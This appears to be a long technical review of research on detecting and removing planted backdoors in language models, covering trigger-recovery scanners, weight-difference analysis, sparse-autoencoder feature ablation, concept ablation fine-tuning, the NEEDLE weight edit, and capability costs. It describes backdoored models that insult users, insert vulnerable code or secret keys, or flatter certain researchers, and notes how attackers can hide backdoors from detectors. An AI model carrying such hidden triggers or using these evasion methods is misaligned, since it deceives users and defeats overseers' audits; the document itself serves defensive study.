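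Of the methods used when the trigger is known, steering transfers best to cases where it is unknown. An auditor who can recognise the bad behaviour can add candidate features to the model's activations on clean prompts and count how often the behaviour appears. But the auditor needs another method to choose the candidates, and cannot check whether ablating a feature stops the backdoor without triggered prompts.

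### Recovering the trigger first

Another option is to find the trigger without SAEs and then use it to search for features. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned training examples and works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes training examples with the trigger in them. The scanner then collects character sequences that recur in this text and splits them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. In the third step, it puts each candidate x in front of ordinary prompts and calculates

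L(x) = average over prompts of (w₁A + w₂H + w₃B)

where the three w's are fixed weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. H measures the uncertainty of the model's output, which falls when a backdoor forces a particular answer, and includes penalties for empty or repetitive output. B is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when the backdoor takes over. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and, in the last step, checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

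The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code. When it missed a fixed-output backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring sequences or ranked outside the top ten.

These rates apply to a narrow range of backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 fixed-output models, all with the deployment tag as the trigger, so the result covers many models and training methods but few triggers. The scanner also relies on the trigger being a fixed piece of text that the model has memorised. It doesn't need a description of the backdoor's behaviour, but its last step uses one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that gives biased advice would require a new test.

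Memorisation reveals the trigger less reliably in other tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone. Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each of six backdoored models and ranked about 72,600 vocabulary entries by how much more often they appeared than in samples from the clean model. Even for the deployment tag, the best trigger token ranked only 2,950th, and in three models the trigger ranked below 71,000th. They tested only the leakage step, with a simpler ranking, so their result does not contradict the full scanner's success rate.

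When the scanner recovers a trigger, an auditor can add it to ordinary prompts, compare activations with and without it, and test the candidate features by ablation. Partial triggers often work too. However, a recovered string may lead the auditor to the wrong features. One string that the scanner recovered more than doubled the rate of insecure code but did not resemble the real trigger, and the model may process it differently.

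### When neither trigger nor behaviour is known

An auditor who has the clean model can look for signs of the backdoor in the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's and found the directions that fine-tuning had made the model write most strongly into the residual stream. They then listed the words each direction would promote in the output. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, the top word was "whale". In 11 of 12 settings, their best variant ranked a word related to the behaviour in its top ten, though in one of them a control model without the backdoor gave the same words. An auditor could use such a word to guess the behaviour and work back towards the trigger.

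Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these models, and a smaller share would probably leave a weaker trace. An attacker can also hide the backdoor from this method by reordering the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its behaviour. Doing so moved the first whale-related word from 1st to 101st in the ranking. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text still ranked that word first, but an attacker can defeat this comparison by training the model to avoid the backdoor's words on clean prompts.

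In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, and compared the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. The comparison is necessary because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when an attacker trained the model to keep this measure low, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt.

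The weights that reveal a trigger are not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the weights used in the measurement to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

SAE features can suggest what to investigate even when the auditor has only the suspect model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent various tools to find unknown behaviours in 56 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE tool, which listed the features most active on 50 general prompts, helped little overall. But on one model biased against AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Three other tools did better on that model, with 14 or 15 successes.

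Most of these behaviours have no narrow trigger. The closest to a backdoor is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. These tools used activations from general prompts, which would be unlikely to activate a feature for Anthropic researchers. A tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The researchers had trained the second version only on the assistant's messages, so a model can reveal something about its trigger without being trained to write it.

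Comparing a model's behaviour across contexts is much more useful than asking whether it has a hidden rule. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that inserts vulnerabilities when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. A blinded auditor almost always concluded that a hidden rule existed, even in a clean model. When asked to name the trigger, the auditor identified it in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and never named it for the clean model. But the outputs under review already included both single-agent and multi-agent tasks, so someone had to think of varying that condition.

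An auditor can also wait for triggered prompts to arrive in ordinary use and try to recognise them by their unusual activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors of this kind had an AUROC above 0.94 when the trigger was the deployment tag and the model had learned the backdoor well. When the trigger was a user biography implying a software engineering job, two standard detectors did little better than chance. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on unusual activations, detected these prompts almost perfectly. If such a method works on other backdoors, the prompts it flags could provide the triggered examples a feature search needs.

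## Making the removal permanent

The ablations described so far leave the backdoor in the weights, so it returns when anyone runs the model without the ablations. A company that offers a model only through its own servers could run the SAE on every request, but a developer who releases the weights cannot make other people do the same.

Removing a backdoor permanently requires changing the model's weights. Researchers have tried ablating features during fine-tuning to prevent a backdoor from forming, and editing a direction out of a model that already has a backdoor.

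### Ablating during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait along with its intended task. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher compares a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and splits the difference into directions, using either an SAE or principal component analysis. A person or a language model then reads the text that most strongly activates each direction and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted trait. Finally, the researcher fine-tunes the original model with those directions removed at a few layers.

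Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. On every forward pass, the training code replaces the activation x at each chosen layer with

x′ = x − Q Qᵀ x

This is the projection used for run-time ablation, applied to several directions at once. Later layers receive only x′, so the model has to predict the training answers without the component that lay along Q at that point.

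The projection also affects the backward pass. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x′, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to x is

g − Q Qᵀ g

Suppose Q contains the single direction (1, 0, 0). The projection changes the activation (2.7, 0.9, 0.3) to (0, 0.9, 0.3), and a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0, −0.2, 0.1). The MLP directly before the projection therefore receives no gradient for what it writes along the first coordinate. Earlier layers can still receive one, because the blocks between them and the projection read the activation before the projection changes it.

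After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally. If the method has worked, the new weights do not rely on the unwanted directions. But the model can still learn the same trait through other directions, or in layers after the last projection.

CAFT also prevents the model from using those directions for legitimate purposes during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead intervenes on the weight gradients, so the model can still use the concept in the forward pass.

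Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods on nine tasks that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as speaking French and giving dangerous advice. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than preventative steering did. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it, so that training shifts the weights less toward that direction, and stops adding it afterwards. The confidence intervals were wide, and none of the unwanted traits was a deliberately planted backdoor. Riché and colleagues also took CAFT's directions from an adapter trained only on the unwanted trait, which differs from the original method.

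### Results against backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues applied CAFT to the shared features they had found by comparing clean and backdoored models. They fine-tuned models on poisoned data with and without the ablation. These are some of the resulting attack success rates:

| Model and backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Jailbreak | 95% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Watching | 100% | 0% |
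| Qwen3-8B, Country | 89% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sentiment | 100% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Country | 32% | 29% |

The Jailbreak and Watching results are the least surprising, since the features came from those two backdoors. The Country copy resembled the Jailbreak one, so Sentiment is the best of these tests of whether CAFT works on an unfamiliar backdoor. On Gemma-3-4B, the Country backdoor barely formed even without CAFT, and the reduction was about three prompts in a hundred. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to their overlap with the model's ordinary ability to refuse.

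It is less clear how much of the effect comes from these particular features. Riché and colleagues point out that setting the learning rate to zero would also keep a model from learning anything unwanted, so a useful test must show that the model still learns what it should. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report whether their CAFT models learned from the clean part of the fine-tuning data, or what happens when five unrelated features are ablated instead. They also trained the Gemma CAFT models at a tenth of their usual learning rate, which alone could have weakened the backdoors.

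They did check general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The averages below cover five backdoors, and the last two columns show Watching separately:

| Model | Ordinary, average | CAFT, average | Ordinary, Watching | CAFT, Watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4% | 69.4% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
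| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 24.7% | 25.8% | 24.8% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The two Qwen models score at chance with and without CAFT, so these rows provide no evidence about whether CAFT preserves capability. Models of this size normally do far better, so the test or the fine-tuning was probably faulty.

Another reason the Gemma averages are misleading is that CAFT's apparent improvement of both models comes almost entirely from Watching, where ordinary fine-tuning did a lot of damage. Across the other four backdoors, CAFT barely changes the 12B model's score and lowers the 4B model's by about 1.4 points. The CAFT runs may have avoided the damage from Watching because they used a lower learning rate. The Llama results are therefore the clearest evidence that CAFT does little harm. Qwen3-8B, the model with the strongest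 suppression figures, has no MMLU result.

CAFT prevents a backdoor from forming but does not remove one that already exists. It suits a developer who has a clean model and wants to fine-tune it on data from an untrusted source. Using it on an already backdoored model might preserve the backdoor. The projection would block the backdoor's signal along the ablated directions, so training would probably do little to change the weights that produce that signal. The backdoor could work as before once the developer removed the projection.

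### Editing a direction out of the weights

A projection can also become part of the weights, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* If a matrix W adds Wz to the residual stream, then projecting out a unit direction d gives

Wz − d dᵀ(Wz) = (W − d dᵀW) z

Replacing W with W − d dᵀW has the same effect as the run-time projection and adds no computation. Keeping d out of the residual stream entirely requires making this change to the token embedding and to the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP.

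Subtracting an SAE feature removes h_k d_k, where h_k comes from an encoder that sets small values to zero. No fixed matrix can reproduce that step, so a developer who edits the feature out of the weights can use its decoder direction but not its encoder. Without the encoder, which limited the ablation to tokens where the feature was active, the edit acts on every token.

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) edits backdoors out of the weights without an SAE. Its method, NEEDLE, needs the trigger but not a clean model or the poisoned data. At each layer, NEEDLE averages the activations separately over the model's responses to triggered prompts and to clean prompts. It takes the difference between the two averages, removes the part that lies along the clean average, and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b. Because b is perpendicular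 to the clean average, projecting b out leaves that average unchanged.

Kim and colleagues found that b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing b also makes the model less likely to refuse. To prevent this, they compare refusals of harmful prompts with compliant answers and extract four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. They then take the part of b that lies outside these directions and use it for the edit:

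u = b − R Rᵀ b

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖² and Rᵀu = 0, the edited matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

For example, suppose that refusal uses the single direction (0, 1, 0), that b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and that a layer writes the vector (1, 1, 0). An ordinary projection changes this vector to (−0.12, 0.16, 0), which loses most of the refusal component. NEEDLE changes it to (−0.75, 1, 0), which is also perpendicular to b but keeps the refusal component intact. However, NEEDLE changes the first coordinate more than the ordinary projection does. The more b overlaps with the refusal directions, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be.

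Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so preserving refusal in each matrix doesn't fully preserve it in the activations. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, they recompute the activations and fit a small correction to that layer's MLP output matrix.

NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. The tests used three backdoors, which made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a secret API key into code. Each backdoor had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a stated year.

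The most relevant comparison is with overwrite fine-tuning, which also requires the trigger and trains the model to answer triggered prompts normally. The table averages over the two triggers. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Attack success, NEEDLE | Attack success, overwrite | Harmful answers, NEEDLE | Harmful answers, overwrite |
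|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 1.8% | 0% | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Gemma, refusal | 3.3% | 0.5% | +6.7 | +15.4 |
| Gemma, API key | 0% | 87.8% | +0.7 | +12.8 |
| Qwen, insult | 1.5% | 0.5% | −12.3 | −8.3 |
| Qwen, refusal | 13.5% | 0.5% | +2.1 | +18.2 |
| Qwen, API key | 0% | 87.8% | −1.1 | +0.4 |

NEEDLE has the lower average success rate only because overwrite fine-tuning failed on the API-key backdoor, and that comparison isn't quite fair. The API-key backdoor works only on coding requests, and its training data had already taught the model to answer other triggered prompts normally. Kim and colleagues computed NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts but used general instructions for overwrite fine-tuning. Overwrite fine-tuning might have worked much better with triggered coding requests.

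On the other two behaviours, overwrite fine-tuning stopped the backdoor slightly more reliably than NEEDLE. NEEDLE's main advantage there is that it increased harmful answers much less than overwrite fine-tuning did when removing the refusal backdoors. Those backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, probably because they can still act through the refusal directions that the edit preserves.

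The cost to general capability was small. Benchmark scores fell by a relative 0.5% on Gemma and 0.7% on Qwen, averaged over the six backdoors. For Gemma's insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger, the loss was only 0.2%. Kim and colleagues used that backdoor to test each part of the method:

| Version of the edit | Attack success | Capability loss | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal directions preserved | 5.5% | 0.3% | 14.0 points |
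| One preserved | 2.0% | 0.7% | 11.6 points |
| Four preserved, edited in one step | 3.0% | 0.0% | 7.1 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 points |
| Full method, layers 1 to 34 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.1 points |

Without refusal preservation, the edit barely reduces measured capability but makes the model noticeably less safe, so checking only the benchmarks would miss the damage. Preserving four refusal directions accounts for most of the improvement, while working layer by layer adds little. Editing every layer removes the backdoor more effectively and produces fewer harmful answers, but it reduces capability much more.

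On Qwen, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.7 points, but only because it fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor. For the other five, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

### What an SAE adds

When the trigger is known, NEEDLE suggests that an SAE may be unnecessary. Computing b takes two sets of responses and some averaging, without training a dictionary or searching its features. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues compared SAE directions with contrast directions in a weight edit or during fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence that an SAE would do better.

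The contrast vector b captures everything that differs on average between triggered and clean responses. For the insult backdoor, that probably includes both the content of the insult and the signal from the trigger. An SAE might help by splitting this difference into features, so that a researcher could exclude those that also serve refusal. But decoder directions can overlap too, and NEEDLE already protects refusal without an SAE. Interpreting the directions doesn't require an SAE either. In their version of CAFT, Riché and colleagues had a language model label principal components from the text that activated them.

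An SAE is more clearly useful when the trigger is unknown, because the defender then has no triggered prompts to contrast with clean ones. Mahmoud and colleagues could apply CAFT to the Sentiment backdoor without its trigger because they had found the features in other backdoors. But a contrast direction can also transfer between backdoors. At run time, subtracting a direction computed from a single planted backdoor cut the success of the unseen Refusal backdoor by 77%, more than intervening on the shared feature F33881 did. The same subtraction had no effect on the Sentiment backdoor planted with LoRA, which intervening on F33881 almost eliminated. The two approaches may therefore work against different backdoors.

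### Whether the backdoor is gone

Parts of a backdoor may remain in the weights even after an edit lowers the attack success rate. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) examines where poisoned fine-tuning stores a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat by resetting some of the weight changes to zero and checking whether the trigger still works. Resetting all the changes to the MLPs stopped the backdoor, but resetting all the changes to the attention layers did not.

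The backdoor was spread widely over the MLPs. It survived when Li and Kim reset the MLP changes in any run of fewer than 12 consecutive blocks, and even when they shuffled the changes among blocks. When they also reset the attention changes in the same blocks, four to six blocks were enough to stop it. They suggest that attention amplifies the trigger's signal and the MLPs connect it to the behaviour.

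Li and Kim conclude that activation in any single block can produce the behaviour. That seems too strong, because resetting 12 of the model's 32 blocks stopped the backdoor even though the other 20 kept their poisoned MLP changes. The results do show that the backdoor is considerably redundant. This could explain why ablating a feature at one layer sometimes fails, since later MLPs can write the signal again. NEEDLE may succeed because it edits 23 layers. Redundancy in the weights is compatible with a simple direction in the activations, because many MLPs could contribute to a backdoor while writing in similar directions.

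Li and Kim used these findings to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They planted six new backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model and trained a clean counterpart for each. They then looked for MLP channels that poisoning changed strongly and in a consistent direction. In the 7B model, they reinitialised the top 3% of channels and fine-tuned briefly on 200 clean examples. The average success rate fell from 82% to 7% for refusal backdoors and from 28% to 2% for backdoors that change the sentiment of answers. The starting rate for sentiment backdoors was low partly because two of the five attacks had worked on fewer than 5% of triggered prompts. In the 13B model, refusal backdoors still worked 26% of the time after the procedure. When Kim and colleagues tried the method on their own backdoors, the attacks still worked an average of 38% of the time on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

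A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor would also have to use such a method on clean models. *Plato's Form* (2026) tests this for a related technique, which suppresses weight changes resembling those in known backdoored models. It reports that clean models kept their accuracy.

Testing a removal with only the original trigger could miss other triggers that still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger can also set off a backdoor. The model may also still give the target response without any trigger. After NEEDLE removed the "BadMagic" insult backdoor from Gemma, the trigger no longer made a difference, but the model still gave the insult on 3% of triggered prompts and 3% of clean ones.

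Later training could also restore a removed behaviour. Glass and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of five models, reducing the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data containing about 0.1% refusals. Fine-tuning undid only about 0.4% of the weight edit on average, but the refusal rate rose to 61% because the models learned another way to refuse. After reinforcement learning on different data, which gave a weaker signal in favour of refusing, the rate was only 7%.

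A backdoor may not return as easily as refusal, which is a common behaviour that the models had learned thoroughly. Clean fine-tuning data would contain no examples that reward the backdoor, but a few new poisoned examples might restore it. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model could relearn a backdoor that NEEDLE has removed. The experiment by Glass and colleagues shows that a removed behaviour can return even when the edit remains intact, so a developer would need to test for it again after further training. Attackers may also adapt to these defences, and they can tamper with the SAE itself.

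Training a model to ignore one trigger can have wider effects than editing out one direction. Bouger and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, with 1% of the samples (about 200 texts) containing the trigger followed by the normal continuation. As described earlier, this also suppressed some backdoors with other triggers. Another backdoor usually stayed near full strength until the changes in the model's activations came close to those from removing that backdoor directly, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

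Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then train them away, which they hope will also remove an attacker's backdoor. Lin and colleagues tried this on models that already contained a backdoor unknown to the defender, and report that the average attack success rate fell to 4.4%. The approach requires neither the attacker's trigger nor an SAE, but it may fail to remove backdoors that make the model print a fixed sentence. Those mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds.

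## What ablation does to general capability

An ablation can damage a model's ordinary abilities in three ways, and each one needs its own measurement:

- **Reconstruction cost.** A model that runs on the SAE's reconstruction loses whatever is in the reconstruction error, on every prompt. To measure this, compare the model without the SAE to the model with the SAE in place and nothing ablated. Subtraction, x − h_k d_k, avoids this cost because it keeps the error.
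- **Lost function.** The ablated feature may do something useful on clean prompts. To measure this, run clean prompts with and without the ablation, treating the error the same way both times. Setting the feature to its normal activation instead of zero avoids most of this cost.
- **Overcorrection.** Pushing a feature far below zero can make the text incoherent. To measure this, try several strengths and record the share of incoherent answers next to the attack success rate. Subtraction at a scale of 1 avoids this cost.

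Mean ablation that keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error and computes the mean on clean text comes closest to avoiding all three problems. But an intervention that changes the model's activations less may also leave the backdoor working.

### The cost of running on a reconstruction

SAE developers usually measure reconstruction cost by the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, report the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, use a relative score instead:

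loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

H_original is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not raise the loss, and a score of 0 means that it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with about 80 active features per token recovered 0.979 of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 0.985 after 500 million. With about 160 active features, the score reached 0.988 after 25 million tokens. The lowest score, 0.941, came from an SAE with about 49 active features, but it was also trained on little data, which was selected differently.

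These scores look better than they are because they measure the added loss relative to the effect of deleting the activation, which can be catastrophic. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.5 and rises to 12.5 when zeros replace the activation. A score of 0.985 then means an extra loss of 0.015 × 10 = 0.15 per token, which raises perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 16%. At 0.941, the extra loss is 0.59 and perplexity rises by 80%. The real figures depend on H_zero, which varies with the model and the layer.

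The damage to general capability also depends on which activations the SAE replaces. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although all three left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. This makes sense because an error in an MLP's output affects one layer's contribution, while the same relative error in the residual stream affects the sum of all the layers so far. It also fits the Gaperon results at layer 15, where only residual-stream SAEs destroyed the language switch. Unfortunately, ablation at that layer worked only with those SAEs.

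An average over ordinary text can hide the loss of a particular ability. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured reconstruction on a single task in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. The model must continue a sentence that names two people and stops just before the name of the one receiving something from the other. The researchers measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, then calculated how much of it remained when reconstructions replaced the model's original activations.

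They also ran the reverse test, which replaces each activation x with

average activation + (x − x̂)

Replacing every feature's activation with its average across prompts keeps only the reconstruction error and what all the prompts have in common. If the model can still do the task, the error contains information that the task needs. The same test on triggered prompts would show whether part of a backdoor is in the error, as long as the averages come from clean prompts.

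Developers can reduce the performance lost to SAE reconstruction by training the SAE to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs this way, penalizing any difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions from the reconstructed activations. A defender who plans to keep an SAE in the model permanently could do the same.

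For such a defender, it may not matter if the reconstruction destroys the backdoor before anyone ablates a feature. Some of the Gaperon SAEs trained without triggers largely did this, so inserting them would have been a defence that required no knowledge of the trigger. How good a defence it would have been depends on what else the reconstruction destroyed, and Antoun and colleagues did not run a capability benchmark.

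In their sample outputs from other SAEs, the triggered French text contained small errors when an SAE was in place and nothing was ablated, such as "l clé" for "la clé" and "ce article" for "cet article". After a successful ablation, the English continuation in their example was fluent. These few short excerpts are weak evidence, and the model may make similar mistakes without an SAE.

### Why very sparse SAEs can find a trigger

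An SAE that allows only one or two active features per token can still isolate a trigger. With one active feature, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + h_k d_k

so the SAE has to describe the whole activation by a position along a single line. If the trigger makes the largest contribution to the activation, training favours using that one feature for the trigger. The feature can then have an F1 near 1, while the reconstruction omits everything else about the token.

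In the earlier three-coordinate example, the trigger's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the topic's is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation is (2.7, 0.9, 0.3) with the trigger and (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) without it. If the SAE can use only the better-fitting direction at its best strength, it produces these reconstructions:

| Prompt | Feature used | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Trigger | (2.7, 0, 0) |
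| Clean | Topic | (0.68, 0.91, 0) |

The trigger feature separates the two prompts perfectly, but the reconstruction of the triggered prompt has lost the topic. Ablating the trigger feature then leaves (0, 0, 0), from which the model could not give a sensible answer. F1 therefore does not measure whether the model can run on the reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature could in theory have a separate entry for each activation, and so reconstruct every activation perfectly while explaining nothing. They recommend 50 to 150 active features per token as a compromise between their tests. The Gaperon SAEs labelled 1 to 5 may have many more active features than their labels indicate.

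### Removing knowledge with SAE features

Researchers have studied the side effects of SAE interventions more closely in work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (WMDP-bio). The older model, gemma-2b-it, answered 44.0% of the questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers tested unlearning only on the 172 questions that this model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

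One study's intervention sets a feature to a fixed negative value wherever it is active and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The study measured side effects with questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing, and with the increase in loss on 50,000 tokens of web text.

One feature in gemma-2b-it responds to text about evolution and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model's answer began to change with the feature set to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall even at −30.

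Setting the feature to −20 is mostly steering. Even at the feature's highest activation on the biology text, 10.88, this subtracts 30.88, or 2.8 times what ablation would. The unrelated test was also small, with 97 questions, all of which the model could already answer correctly in every order, so damage to less secure knowledge might not have shown up.

Removing more knowledge had larger side effects. In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues intervened on 10, 20 or 50 features and compared the results with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the weights to disrupt activations on hazardous text. Both methods could lower biology accuracy by similar amounts. The SAE method hurt performance on unrelated questions more but increased loss on web text less, so which method looked better depended on which of these two measures was used.

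A model can score lower on biology questions without having lost the knowledge. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" to 62% of questions, up from 25%, so part of its lower score may come from favoring "A".

Karvonen and colleagues later turned this experiment into a benchmark that limits the side effects. For each SAE they try 16 settings, which vary how many features to use, how often those features may be active on ordinary text, and how negative to make them. They discard any setting that lowers accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99% of its original level, and report the best unlearning result among the rest.

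Under this limit, little unlearning was possible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested 12 SAEs and found unlearning scores between 0.006 and 0.090. The score is probably the share of biology questions that the model no longer answers correctly, in which case the best SAE made the model fail about 9% of them. Scores also depend on the layer. In published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, Karvonen and colleagues found scores near zero at the latest layer they tested, whatever the dictionary size.

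Farrell and colleagues restrict interventions to tokens where a feature is active, which is important for limiting side effects. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes earlier SAE methods as adding a multiple of a decoder direction to the residual stream. Without that restriction, the addition would change the residual stream at every token, including tokens unrelated to biology.

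Intervening on several features together can cause damage that tests of single features miss. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) strongly suppressed three features together in Qwen3-1.7B, with a coefficient of −500. Recipes and instructions about tyres kept their sentence structure but had placeholder text in place of content, and an explanation of an engine went into a loop. The model still worked when only one of the three features was suppressed. For another feature, the breakdown of the text entirely explained an apparent rise and fall in the effect as intervention strength increased.

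### When a backdoor is cheaper to remove

Removing a backdoor may not require the overcorrection that unlearning seems to need. Zeroing features had no noticeable effect on the model's biology knowledge, but zeroing them in one Gaperon SAE reduced French answers from 82% to 3%. Knowledge is probably spread over many features, and Karvonen and colleagues note that zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it. If a backdoor depends on one signal at the end of the trigger, there are fewer features to find.

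A trigger feature is also rarely active on clean text. Farrell and colleagues' example threshold allows features active on up to 1% of ordinary tokens, or ten tokens in a 1,000-token document. Feature 11807 in Gaperon was active on roughly ten of 100 million control tokens, so subtracting it would change about one 1,000-token document in 10,000.

Subtracting a rarely active feature's contribution leaves most tokens unchanged, but some ablation formulas change every token. Antoun and colleagues used one of these, reconstruction ablation, so their intervention did not benefit from how rarely feature 11807 is active.

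They also ablated up to ten features at once, and only some of these were as selective. At their F1 cut-off of 0.05, with 5,000 triggered prompts, a feature could be active on as many as 190,000 control tokens (0.19%). That is about two tokens per 1,000-token document, within the range that Farrell and colleagues allowed for knowledge features. Ablating only the best feature would probably harm general capability less, and in the enriched layer-15 SAEs that feature accounted for most of the effect.

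Some backdoors rely on features that have ordinary uses. Removing these can be expensive even if they are rarely active overall:

- **Refusal.** Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors reuse the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. NEEDLE's weight edits showed the danger, since without special protection for refusal they barely affected benchmarks but made the model give many more harmful answers.
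- **A language.** A backdoor that switches to French may use the features that the model needs to translate into French.
- **A topic.** The two features that controlled the inductive backdoor about Israel also responded to Hebrew text, so ablating them could harm the model's Hebrew.

General tests can miss damage to a narrow capability. If Hebrew makes up 0.1% of the test tokens and an ablation adds 1 to the loss on each of them, which would be severe, the average loss would rise by only 0.001. Scores on an English multiple-choice test such as MMLU might not change. The evaluation also needs prompts where the backdoor's behaviour is the correct response, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse or sentences to translate into French.

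### What the backdoor studies measured

The table covers the main studies in which researchers tried to remove a backdoor by changing activations or editing a direction out of the weights.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Capability measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | Zeroing 10 to 200 features | No, only sample conversations |
| TinyStories research sprint | 33 million parameters | Scaled subtraction and a gradient method | Only how ordinary the resulting stories were |
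| Kulumba and colleagues | 8 billion | Replacing the whole activation at one token | No, only sample outputs |
| Antoun and colleagues | 1.5 and 8 billion | Reconstruction ablation | No, only the language of the answers |
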